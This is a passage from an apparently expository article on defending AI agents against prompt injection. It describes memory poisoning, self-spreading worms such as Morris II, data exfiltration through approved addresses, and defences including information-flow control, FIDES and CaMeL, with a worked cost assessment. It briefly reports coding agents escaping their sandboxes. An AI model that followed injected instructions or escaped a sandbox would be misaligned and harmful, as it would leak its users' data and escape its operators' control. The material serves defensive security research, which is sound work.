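A memory that already holds a lot of other material offers some protection. When the memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the attack worked in 0% to 5.3% of later sessions, depending on the system. But a series averaged about 22 tasks, which gave the attack many chances to work. With Memora, it still worked at least once in 45% of the series.

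Whether an agent saves a false memory also depends on its model. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tried to plant false memories through documents. Of the memories meant to change an agent's later actions, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% when it controlled its own memory, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. Agents retrieved at least 94% of the saved memories when the user's next request was on a related topic, but no more than 18% when it wasn't. An attacker who can guess what the user will ask about therefore has a large advantage.

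Filters designed for ordinary injections don't help much against attacks stored in memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that existing defences cover these attacks only partly. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026), Xie, Zhu and colleagues tested four open-source filters, which caught at most 14.8% of attacks when the injected text first arrived and 36.2% when it reappeared in a later session.

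### From Morris II to later worms

An instruction can also spread from one person's agent to another's. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a text-based worm (a program that spreads by copying itself). It arrived in an email to an AI email assistant, which stored the message with the user's other mail. When the assistant later retrieved the message to help write a new email, it followed the message's instructions and copied them into the outgoing text. The recipient's assistant could then do the same. The attack could also steal data and send spam.

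Brodt and colleagues list several successors that copied themselves by different routes. Prompt Infection (October 2024) spread between agents in one system. AgentHopper (2025) spread between coding agents through shared code repositories. ZombieAgent (January 2026) combined self-copying text with ChatGPT's long-term memory, so it didn't depend on the assistant retrieving the right email. The list doesn't include the number of victims for any of them.

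A worm keeps spreading only if each infected assistant infects more than one other on average. Suppose an assistant emails 100 people, 20 of them use a similar assistant, and half of those assistants later retrieve the message. If each of these ten obeys and copies the text with probability $c$, the average number of new infections is $10c$. If $c$ is 1%, the average is 0.1 and the worm soon dies out. The worm grows only if $c$ is above 10%. These figures are invented, and recent models usually resist single attempts. But many companies use the same few models, so a text that works on one assistant may well work on most others.

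### Following the text instead of the agent

These cases all support checking the conditions along the flow of data. Permissions belong to agents and sessions, but an attacker's text can keep its influence when an agent summarises it, saves it or passes it on. Harm becomes possible wherever that text reaches a point where the other conditions hold, and an assessment of only one agent or session can't find such a point in another.

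Xie and colleagues make a similar argument, comparing stored injections with taint propagation, the spread of data through a program from a source to a sink. They want security work to cover the whole life of a piece of information, including what a system may store, when a later session may see it, and how much it may influence that session.

The obvious objection is that almost everything in a company would then count as untrusted. If the supplier's email is untrusted, so are the agent's summary of it, the price list based on that summary and the budget based on the price list. A commenter raised this problem with Willison, using the example of a database that stores a single email. Spreading the label also overstates the danger, because the attacker's text often doesn't survive. In *MemoryDojo*, before the researchers adapted the text, Mem0 saved no recognisable part of it in 39% of cases.

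A company can avoid part of the problem by labelling each record instead of the whole database. An untrusted label also doesn't have to block anything by itself, but it matters when the agent is about to do something consequential. An agent can summarise untrusted text if it has no private data and nothing important depends on the summary.

Another reply is to let people restore trust. Meta's hypothetical coding agent filters out data by author, and a person can readmit material that the filter wrongly blocked. This works when such cases are rare. If the purchasing agent opens 400 files a day and a quarter contain outsiders' text, someone would have to review 100 files a day, which could cause approval fatigue. The reviewer might also miss text in a colour that doesn't show on the screen. Reviewing a short fact taken from the email, such as a delivery date, and marking only that fact as trusted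 would be easier. Reviewing entries before they are saved to memory is also efficient, because one decision covers every later session that uses the entry.

A third reply is to score trust instead of treating it as a yes or no. A regular supplier might score higher than a stranger, and an employee higher still. The company could then let text from a regular supplier change a delivery date but not a bank account.

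Xie and colleagues provide some support for giving up what they call "flat trust", though they don't test a scoring system. They found that agents already give stored text unequal influence, but on the poor basis of where it is stored rather than who wrote it. Text in a place that the agent loads automatically reached every later session, while text that the agent had to search for reached only about half. The effect also depended on the attacker's aim. Planted text changed facts that the agent relied on in 73.6% of cases, its actions in 35.5% and its preferences in only 6.8%. A company might therefore want to require a higher score than its developers would expect before an agent relies on a stored fact.

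A system that uses scores needs a rule for combining them. Suppose an agent writes a summary from nine employees' documents, each scored 0.9, and one stranger's email, scored 0.2. The average is 0.83, which would let the stranger's instructions pass as nearly trusted. Using the lowest score, 0.2, is safer, but low scores then spread through the company's files just as the untrusted label did. A score based on the sender has the same weakness as Meta's filter, because an attacker may take over a trusted account.

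## Removing a condition, and what it costs

Once a company knows which agents and sessions meet all three conditions, it can restrict what they can read, limit what they can do without approval, or make their searches less productive. Each measure also hinders legitimate work, and how much depends on the mechanism.

### Narrowing what the agent can read

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Meta describes its Rule of Two as a supplement to this principle, not a substitute. The principle is easiest to apply to a program that does one job, but an agent's job changes with every request, so its permissions need to be set for each task. When the purchasing manager asks for a summary of one email, a program outside the model would give the agent access to that message and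 withdraw the access when the task ends.

Somebody has to specify what each task needs. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can list every input a tool might properly receive, since a travel agent's list would have to include every city and landmark. Its system monitors an agent during a trial period and derives rules for each tool from the agent's behaviour. A rule might allow any email address at the company's own domain. The system also records the order in which the agent uses its tools, and treats any sequence that did not occur during the trial as a violation. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that nobody attacks the agent during the trial, and it may block a legitimate task that comes up only once a year.

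Rules that limit an agent's use of tools can prevent most attacks with little loss of performance. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) quotes results for Progent, a system that enforces such rules, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted injections. The rules cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks completed without an attack fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, the agent completed more tasks with the rules than without them, probably because a hijacked agent often fails to finish the user's task. Other limits reduce performance more. *Bounded Agents* (2026) restricts the authority that one agent can pass to another, and reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points on AgentDojo in interactive use.

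Short-lived credentials give an injected agent less time to use them. If the forgotten key in the setup note had expired after an hour, the purchasing agent would have gained nothing by reading it later. But an agent can still use a credential until it expires. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, describes keeping credentials away from the agent altogether. A separate process holds the key and adds it to the agent's request. That process must also fix the address and let the agent choose only a tool and its parameters, because otherwise an attacker could have the request sent to their own server with the key attached. With this setup, the agent can use a service only if someone has written a tool for it. It can also still misuse the tools it has, since an agent that never sees the payroll key can ask a payroll tool for salaries.

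### Limiting what the agent can do

With fixed destinations, the mail program accepts only addresses on a list that the agent can't edit, so an injection can't create an exception. The list still has to be right, since both EchoLeak and ForcedLeak sent data out through approved addresses. McKerchar writes that comprehensive limits on outgoing traffic could take an agent out of the lethal trifecta entirely, but that an agent meant to research the web can't work within a tight list. He suggests a looser version that ties each secret to the services allowed to receive it. Monitoring software records where a key goes the first time, then blocks it from going anywhere else. This avoids writing a list by hand but assumes that the first use was legitimate.

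A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the code inside it can use. It suits tools that run code, because nobody can list in advance everything that code might do. According to McKerchar, most coding agents come with a sandbox, but many leave it off by default. He mentions several cases of agents escaping, sometimes because they couldn't finish the task inside. Even a perfect sandbox can't protect what the agent needs for its work. An agent that holds a secret and has an internet connection can leak the secret from inside.

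Reversible defaults let somebody undo a harmful operation. A delete tool can move files to a bin and keep them for 30 days, and a mail program can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. The agent must not have permission to empty the bin or skip the wait. These defaults require little more than storage and some delay, but they only help if somebody notices the problem in time.

None of this prevents harm from actions the limits allow. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, which argues strongly for limits outside the model, acknowledges that someone with permission to send email can still send harmful email.

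### Making searches less productive

The simplest way to stop an agent from searching is to remove the search tool when the task doesn't need it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence called Tool Filter, in which the model picks the tools it will need before it reads any outside text and loses access to the rest. On AgentDojo, 20 injections succeeded with the filter and 152 without it. The attacker already knew which tools the agent had, so the result shows that the filter stops harmful actions but doesn't show whether it stops reconnaissance. The filter would still remove document search from an agent that only has to summarise one email. It would also make the agent fail if the email referred to an order that the agent had to look up.

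Network segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only listed connections between them. If the purchasing agent's computer can connect to the mail server and the ordering system but not to payroll, a scan from that computer won't find payroll. Administrators have to add a connection whenever somebody's job changes, and a service that two zones share can undo the separation, much as a shared cache connected two separate jobs in Clinejection. Segmentation also gives little protection against an office assistant that searches through approved connectors, because those connections are allowed.

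A decoy is a file or credential that no honest task requires, and it raises an alarm when somebody opens or uses it. Suppose a search for contracts returns ten files, two of them decoys, and an injected agent opens three at random. The chance that it opens at least one decoy is

$$1-\frac{8}{10}\cdot\frac{7}{9}\cdot\frac{6}{8} \approx 53\%$$

But the manager's own searches would return the same decoys, so an assistant that retrieves documents broadly would cause many false alarms. Decoy credentials avoid most false alarms, because a legitimate task might involve reading a file that contains one but would never involve logging in with it. Both kinds of alarm have to stop the session automatically, since the agent may need only seconds to send out what it has found.

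### Information-flow control on one request

Information-flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity, and blocks operations not permitted for data with those labels. Costa and colleagues give each item two labels, one recording whether it is trusted and the other listing who may read it. Suppose the manager asks her agent to summarise the supplier's latest email and send the summary to the warehouse manager.

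1. A program labels her request as trusted.
2. The mail tool returns the email with an untrusted label. Its permitted readers are the supplier and the manager.
3. The agent reads the email. Anything the agent now writes or decides could depend on it, so the program labels the whole context untrusted.
4. The hidden paragraph makes the agent open a rival's contract, which only the manager and the legal team may read. The manager is the only person allowed to read both the email and the contract, so she becomes the only permitted reader of the context.
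5. The agent tries to send the contract to an outside address. Before the mail tool runs, a policy engine, which is an ordinary program with no language model in it, checks the labels.

If the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the labels combine as follows:

$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

and $z$ is trusted only if both $x$ and $y$ are. The engine applies two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a consequential operation only if the agent chose it in a trusted context. The reader rule allows data to go only to people who may already read it. The attacker's email breaks both, so the engine blocks it even though the model was completely fooled.

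The same rules apply to the warehouse manager's own request. When the agent tries to send the summary, its context is untrusted and she wasn't a recipient of the supplier's email, so the engine has to block the summary or ask her to confirm it.

The reader rule also prevents mistakes that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an employee, Alex, asks an agent to deal with his unanswered mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see it yet, has asked about it. Once the agent has read both messages, Alex is the only permitted reader of its reply, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own.

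The guarantee covers information the agent sends directly, but not what others could infer from its behaviour. If the agent emails a supplier only when a rival's price is lower, the supplier learns something about that price even from an empty message. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would essentially bar an agent that had read anything secret from taking any action outsiders could see.

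### FIDES and CaMeL

Two designs from 2025 let more honest requests through by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Both build on a proposal that Willison published in 2023. In FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, the manager's request would go like this:

1. The planning model calls the mail tool. A program stores the text of the email and gives the planning model only a name for it.
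2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the stored text. The program stores the summary under another name, still labelled untrusted.
3. The planning model tells the mail tool to send the stored summary to the warehouse manager.

The planning model's context never contained the supplier's text, so the call to send the summary came from a trusted context. The hidden paragraph can make the second model write a misleading summary, but it can't trigger a tool call.

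Some tasks require the planning model to use information from the text, such as "if the supplier asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar". FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, which leaves very little room for an attack. The planning model can also read the full text, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy engine blocks consequential operations from then on.

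CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is stricter. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planning model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task. An interpreter then runs the program, and a second model extracts values from untrusted text. Each value carries tags for its sources and permitted readers. An injection can change a value, such as an address, but can't add a step to the program. The tags are meant to catch such changes, but they work only where a policy checks them. In a CaMeL-style example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email and keeps its untrusted tag. The policy checks only the subject and body, so the message is sent, and it would be sent even if an attacker had altered the address.

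*Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security in its original evaluation, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Costa and colleagues found that no real injection succeeded once FIDES enforced its policies. The table gives the percentage of tasks their agents completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
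|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and policy checks only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered some of the task completion lost with labels alone, and did better with a stronger reasoning model. It is unlikely to recover all of it, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Injections rely on the same behavior, so FIDES blocks these tasks on purpose.

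### What happened in later tests and products

Few attacks on CaMeL succeeded in 2026 tests. *CapLite* (2026) tested it with 15 models, and 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 did. CaMeL's usefulness varied far more. When not under attack, the adapted version that *SecureClaw* tested completed 29 of 97 tasks (30%), while SecureClaw's own design completed 59. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a result of 0% on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, and suggests that CaMeL can't handle tasks that go beyond the user's first message.

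Each of these papers promotes a competing design, and their models, adaptations and benchmarks differ, so 77% and 30% don't measure the same thing. Still, they suggest that much of the lost usefulness comes from CaMeL's fixed plan rather than from tracking labels. The design in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* also tracks information but lets the agent plan as it goes, and its structure caused about 4% of tasks to fail. The design in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) also has no separate planner, and it completes about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. *CapLite* claims the same usefulness as CaMeL for less than a fifth of the price, and *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters.

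*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests a harder case, in which the attacker plants false data but no instructions. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and 25.0% of the time against CaMeL without policies. Ordinary policies reduced the success rate only to 23.1%. A strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, reduced it to zero, but according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

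*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to several agents that work together, so that text planted in a database stays untrusted when it passes from one agent to another. In the earlier example, the ticket agent's request would have reached the records agent labelled as coming from a customer's ticket. Developers have to document once, in advance, what each tool returns.

Real products are at an early stage. In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The most serious limitation listed in Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) is that unlabelled tools count as trusted, so a forgotten label leaves an unnoticed gap. GitHub's command-line agent also has experimental support, which doesn't yet cover all tools. GitHub's labels mark private code repositories as trusted, even though they can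 contain text from outsiders. McKerchar found that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or a similar design. Microsoft's posts don't report how many companies use FIDES or whether it has stopped a real attack.

### Measuring autonomy

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Microsoft, argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that most comparisons are unfair to information-flow control. Researchers count a task as failed if the policy engine blocks it, then compare the result with an unprotected agent that has no restrictions. In practice, many companies would require such an agent to get approval before each consequential operation. The team therefore proposes measuring autonomy, defined as the fraction of consequential actions that an agent can take without human approval while staying secure.

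The experiments don't report that fraction directly. They count the approvals needed across all successfully completed tasks, and the share of tasks completed within a limit of $k$ approvals each:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

The team also built Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES that knows the security rules and plans around them. Before reading untrusted text, it has to explain why it needs to and what it will do next. It can also ask the user to endorse a text as trusted, so that the user doesn't have to approve each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of giving ten approvals. The table shows the results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo.

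| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed | Completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Labels and policy checks only | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

Prudentia needed about a seventh as many approvals as the unprotected agent and completed more tasks. The advantage depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals and FIDES 7.8, partly because FIDES completed fewer tasks. Prudentia also completed fewer tasks without approval. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. But the legitimate tasks there were only posting a comment and upvoting a post, which don't require the agent to read anything an attacker wrote.

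No people took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person approves every legitimate request and stops every injected one, which is generous given that only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue, but an endorsement carries more risk than a single approval. If the manager endorses an email without seeing its hidden paragraph, that paragraph gains the same authority as her own request, and the agent can act on it without asking again.

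The guarantee also depends on correct labels and trustworthy tools, and it doesn't cover a model that misinterprets the user's request. Planning takes extra computation too. With GPT-4o, the average cost of a banking task rose tenfold, from about 0.4 cents with labels alone to 3.9 cents with Prudentia. That is still too small an amount to give a company much reason to reject it.

### Is the lost work worth it?

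*Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) argues that an overly restrictive defence only replaces unsafe actions with lost usefulness and made-up answers, and that these are unacceptable in real use. McKerchar, who favours limits outside the model, has also seen pilot projects fail because the agents could do too little. Supporters of tight restrictions answer that the harm from a blocked task is known and usually small, while a hijacked agent can lose everything it can access.

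Much of the disagreement is about which baseline to use. With GPT-5, an agent using FIDES completed 57.1% of tasks without approvals. An unprotected agent allowed to act freely completed 72.3%, so a company that would otherwise use one loses 15 percentage points by adopting FIDES. An agent that needed approval for every consequential operation completed only 35.1% of tasks on its own, so a company that already requires those approvals gains 22 points.

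The harm done by blocking tasks also depends on how valuable those tasks are. FIDES tends to block tasks where outside text decides what happens next, such as paying the bill in an attached file. A purchasing department would probably want a person to check that payment anyway, so it loses little. A coding agent that reads and reacts to error messages all day loses far more, and the critics have the better case there. Finding out which case is more typical would take data on the agents companies use, which AgentDojo's 97 invented tasks don't provide.

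### A worked assessment

Every number in this assessment is illustrative unless a named source supplies it. A purchasing agent reads suppliers' email, can search 40,000 documents and can send mail to any address. It has no web access. An injection could make it steal documents, send misleading emails to suppliers, or give the manager a false answer. The starting assumptions are:

- The agent obeys 1% of injections.
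- The attacker already knows where the valuable documents are in 5% of cases. Otherwise the agent finds them by searching 60% of the time. Together, these give a 62% chance of finding them.
- Nothing stops the theft 70% of the time, and a successful theft costs \$400,000.
- Misleading emails go through 50% of the time and cost \$20,000. False answers fool the manager 20% of the time and cost \$30,000.

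Applying the expected-loss formula, each injection costs on average

$$0.01 \times 0.62 \times 0.70 \times \$400{,}000 = \$1{,}736$$

through theft, \$100 through misleading emails and \$60 through false answers, or \$1,896 in total.

There are four possible changes, and each rests on its own assumption. The first limits the agent to the 400 documents its job needs, which removes 99% of the documents but only 85% of their value, because a purchasing agent needs some of the most sensitive ones. The second lets the agent email only colleagues and existing suppliers, but 5% of attackers control one of those addresses. The third requires the manager to approve each email, and the manager misses 25% of the bad ones. The fourth removes search, so the agent can open a document only if somebody names it, and the theft works only for attackers who can name the documents they want.

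The table gives the illustrative expected loss in dollars per injection. The last column gives the total assuming half of attackers control a permitted address.

| Change | Theft | Misleading emails | False answers | Total | Total if half control a permitted address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,736 | 100 | 60 | 1,896 | 1,896 |
| Reach cut to 400 documents | 260 | 100 | 60 | 420 | 420 |
| Recipients fixed | 87 | 100 | 60 | 247 | 1,028 |
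| Confirmation added | 434 | 25 | 60 | 519 | 519 |
| Search removed | 140 | 100 | 60 | 300 | 300 |
| Recipients fixed and reach cut | 13 | 100 | 60 | 173 | 290 |

Fixing recipients helps most under the starting assumptions but is the least effective of the four single changes in the last column. Removing search becomes more effective once more than about 8% of attackers control a permitted address. That is plausible here because the injections arrive in suppliers' email. An attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox can send the instructions from it and receive the documents at the same address.

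Confirmation depends on the manager catching bad requests. If the manager missed as many as Anthropic's testers did, confirmation would reduce the loss only to \$1,646. The obedience rate, by contrast, doesn't affect the ranking of the changes, because it multiplies the loss in every row equally. *Bounded Agents* cites a test of 13 leading models in which between 0.5% and 8.5% of attacks succeeded. Over that range, the loss with no changes runs from \$948 to \$16,116.

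The ranking also leaves out what each change costs the manager. Suppose working without search takes her ten extra minutes a day, or about \$1,830 a year at \$50 an hour. Removing search saves \$1,596 per injection, so it pays for itself only if the agent encounters more than about one competent injection a year. Fixing recipients takes extra time only when she deals with someone new.

Information-flow control would in effect replace the single recipient list with a separate list for each document. A supplier's hijacked mailbox could then receive that supplier's own contract but not its rivals'. The false answers would still cost \$60 per injection, because the manager is allowed to read whatever her agent tells her.
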